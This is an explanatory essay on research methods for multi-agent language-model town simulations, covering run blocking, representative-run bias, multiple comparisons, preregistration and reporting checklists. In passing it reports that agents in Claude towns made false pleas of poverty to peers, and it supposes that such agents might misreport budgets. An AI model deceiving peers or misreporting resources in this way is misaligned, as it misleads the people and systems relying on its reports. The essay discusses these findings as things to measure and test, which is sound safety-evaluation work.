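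If all the Claude towns ran in one week and all the GPT-5-mini towns in the next, an overloaded server or an unannounced update in one of those weeks could look like a difference between the models. To avoid this, the researcher groups the runs into blocks, each with one run of every town. She starts a new block every two days and starts each town in it at a random hour. If the pilot shows that 30 runs are needed, she adds blocks that contain only the two towns in the claim.

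Each block replays a different saved stretch of 15 days of news and weather. If all the runs used the same recording, the result would depend on the news from those 15 days. She also switches off the agents' internet access, because a search could bring in today's news.

She requests dated snapshots and records the model name that the provider returns with every reply. The pilot takes 15 days and the main study 33, so she would have to start by 24 October 2026 to finish before GPT-5-mini's shutdown on 11 December.

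Each block also has its own wording of the prompts. The agents get the town's rules from the constitution, the system prompt and the tool descriptions, so she rewords all three and has a colleague check that the rules are still the same. The differences between runs now include the effects of wording and news, so a gap between the models that is large compared with those differences does not depend on one prompt. Varying the wording also adds noise, and if one block gives an odd result, she will not know whether its wording was the cause.

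### What a representative run can hide

Researchers would have to publish a numbered list of all planned runs before the first one, then report the results of each, including any they replaced. Akkil and colleagues released logs for only one "representative" run per town, which can mislead readers even if that run was chosen honestly.

Suppose towns on one model collapse in 40% of runs and towns on another in 60%. A researcher runs each model five times and presents the more common ending as representative. In 47% of such studies, she will present a surviving town for the first model and a collapsed one for the second, which makes the models look like opposites. In another 10%, she will present the reverse. If she wants to describe one run in detail, she can choose it at random and report the results of the others beside it.

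Choosing among outcomes also raises the risk of false alarms. Akkil and colleagues score each town on 11 indicators, from survival and crime to the number of public posts. Five towns form 10 pairs, which makes 110 possible comparisons. If the towns did not really differ, an average of 5 or 6 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.6%. But a town that dies out within four days scores low on almost everything, so the comparisons are not independent and false alarms would tend to come in clusters.

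The true number of comparisons is even larger because three of the indicators have several parts. One part, the inequality of credits, covers only surviving agents, so a town's measured inequality could fall because its poorest agents had died.

Akkil and colleagues ran no significance tests on these indicators, but a reader who scans the charts for the largest gap faces the same problem. One remedy is a stricter threshold, such as the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons and gives 0.045% for 110. Even with complete separation, a result can meet that threshold only with at least eight runs per town, because seven give a p-value of 0.058%. The *Holm correction*, which *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* uses, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 110, the next with 5% divided by 109, and so on until a p-value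 exceeds its threshold.

The re-planned study has one primary outcome and one pair of towns, so its main claim needs neither correction. She reports the other indicators with their intervals and draws no firm conclusions from them.

Researchers can also choose between statistical tests. If four Claude towns survive and four GPT-5-mini towns collapse, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.029, while a test that compares the towns within each block gives 0.125. Both methods are respectable, so someone who picked one after seeing the results could decide whether the finding was significant.

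### Preregistration

These decisions support a safety claim only if readers can verify that the researcher made them before collecting data. Readers can check this through *preregistration*, which means depositing a public, dated plan of the hypotheses, methods and analysis beforehand. Preregistration has long been required for clinical trials. Psychologists adopted it after a large project repeated a set of published studies and reported in 2015 that 97% of the originals had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

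Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that research on AI agents needs preregistration too. To show how much freedom researchers have, she tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency for estimates to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none and some the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

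Researchers who use her template specify the exact model versions, the full prompts, the primary outcome, the test, and how they will treat refused or unreadable replies. They also have to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and which models they tried. If they plan to test several wordings, they list and report all of them. The plan can include decisions that depend on early results, such as whether to do 10 runs or 30, as long as it states the rule for making them.

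Some economists doubt that registering a plan is worthwhile when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, because anyone can run it again. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a version that works and leave out the failures. A fifteen-day town simulation is too expensive for much of that searching. But once the runs are over, researchers can try another indicator or another definition of collapse in minutes, so the town study needs a registered plan too.

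Preregistration is feasible in this field. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a safety project on groups of language-model agents, labelled the first of its four studies exploratory, registered the other three, and documented two updates to one plan when it had to substitute models.

Researchers can also change a registered plan openly. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a benchmark for single agents, the researchers had planned to include an agent from another vendor in one experiment. None of its 120 pilot episodes showed the collapse they were studying, so they dropped it under a registered stopping rule. They had also planned to re-examine 200 collapsed episodes but found only 106 in their archive, so they used all of those. They report both changes as deviations from the plan.

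A dishonest researcher can still run the study first and register it afterwards. Registration also does not improve a weak design, such as one with only one run per town.

A registered plan also cannot cover unexpected findings. No plan would have listed the statistical report that Lovely, an agent in the mixed town, published about the others' aggression. Vaccaro recommends reporting such findings as exploratory and testing them in a new study. For example, the false pleas of poverty in the Claude town were an exploratory finding in the published run, and the new plan registers the share of Claude towns with at least one confirmed false plea as a secondary outcome.

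### Two proposals for reporting

A reader also needs to know what the researcher ran. *ODD+LLM*, by Downes and colleagues, proposes adding five blocks of questions to ODD, the standard format for describing agent-based models. The questions cover the agents' architecture, their identities, the language model and its settings, each call to the language model, and validation.

The validation block has separate entries for the number of replicates and the unit over which the study reports variance. Readers can therefore distinguish a paper that reports a single run from one that omits the number. Downes and colleagues could not determine the number of replicates in 37% of cases among the 28 simulations they reviewed. Another entry records whether the researchers tested any change in the form of the prompts. For the re-planned towns, the entries would be 10 or 30 replicates for the two main towns,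 the run as the unit, and a new wording in every block.

The checklist makes a study easier to judge but sets no minimum standard, so a study with only one run can still complete it. Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether the checklist helps others rebuild a simulation, or measured how much work it takes.

The *Social Simulation Audit Card*, from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* and its October follow-up, deals with what a researcher may conclude. She states the claim and decides which changes to the setup should matter for it and which should not. Before seeing any results, she registers the changes she will test and a criterion for saying that the claim has survived. She then reports the effects and gives the claim one of four verdicts. Suppose her criterion is that GPT-5-mini towns collapse at least 30 percentage points more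 often than Claude towns:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The claim meets the criterion under every change tested, with enough coverage and precision | The gap stays above 30 points with other prompt layouts, news and memory formats |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the conditions that matter for it | The gap appears when recharging costs credits, but not when it is free |
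| Implementation-sensitive | A choice that should not matter substantially changes the conclusion | The gap disappears when the personas are bullet lists |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise | Three of four GPT-5-mini towns collapse, and one of four Claude towns |

The re-planned study could not support the first verdict by itself. It uses many wordings so that the comparison does not depend on one, but it has only one run per town with each wording. To show that the gap holds with a particular layout, she would need a full set of runs with that layout. A nonsignificant effect of layout would not be enough to show this either, as the May paper warns.

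The card's weak point is that the researcher decides which conditions should matter to her claim. If the gap disappears with bullet lists, she could declare persona layout a relevant condition and report the claim as scope-limited, which sounds much better than implementation-sensitive. Registering the decision in advance makes this harder. She also has to set the tolerance, which is how large a shift the claim allows. In the team's own example, a claim of stable cooperation among GPT-5.2 agents, changing the memory format moved cooperation by 6.2 points, and whether this counts against the claim depends on the tolerance.

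Neither proposal names a journal, conference or safety evaluator that has adopted it, though both are too new for that to mean much. Downes and colleagues did, however, use the card's three levels of claim (exploratory, mechanism and policy) to sort the studies in their review. The 9 papers with policy claims described their main model call less completely than the 11 with mechanism claims, scoring 0.72 out of 2 against 1.00. The groups are small, and the policy papers tended to have more complex agents, so the gap is only suggestive. Preregistration is further along than either proposal because public registries already exist. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to at least ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why.

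### What more runs cannot repair

Suppose that in 30 runs no Claude town collapses or has a crime, the GPT-5-mini towns nearly always collapse, and the result holds under every change of wording. Suppose also that a company wants to use ten Claude agents to handle customer refunds and cites the study as evidence that they are safe.

The refund agents do not pay to stay alive, so the collapse of the town has no counterpart in the company. They also can't punch anyone or set fire to a building. They can approve a false claim or reveal a customer's address, which the agents in the town had no tools to do. Running a thousand more towns would make the estimate of arson extremely precise, but the company would learn nothing about refunds from it.

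The company can still use the town's results to help decide what to test. An agent that lies about its credits to get more from its peers might also misreport a budget, so the company could check for that in its own simulation. Akkil and colleagues recommend testing models in representative mixtures and in the configurations that operators will use. For the company, this means testing with the refund system's own prompts, tools and permissions, and with the same models in the same numbers.

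The company could then compare the simulation with records from the real system on ordinary measures, such as messages per case, tool errors and the share of refunds approved, much as Tomašević and colleagues compared their simulated forum with the real one. If these differ widely, the company has little reason to trust the simulated rate of rare failures. A match is necessary, but it may still be weak evidence of how the agents behave when something goes wrong.
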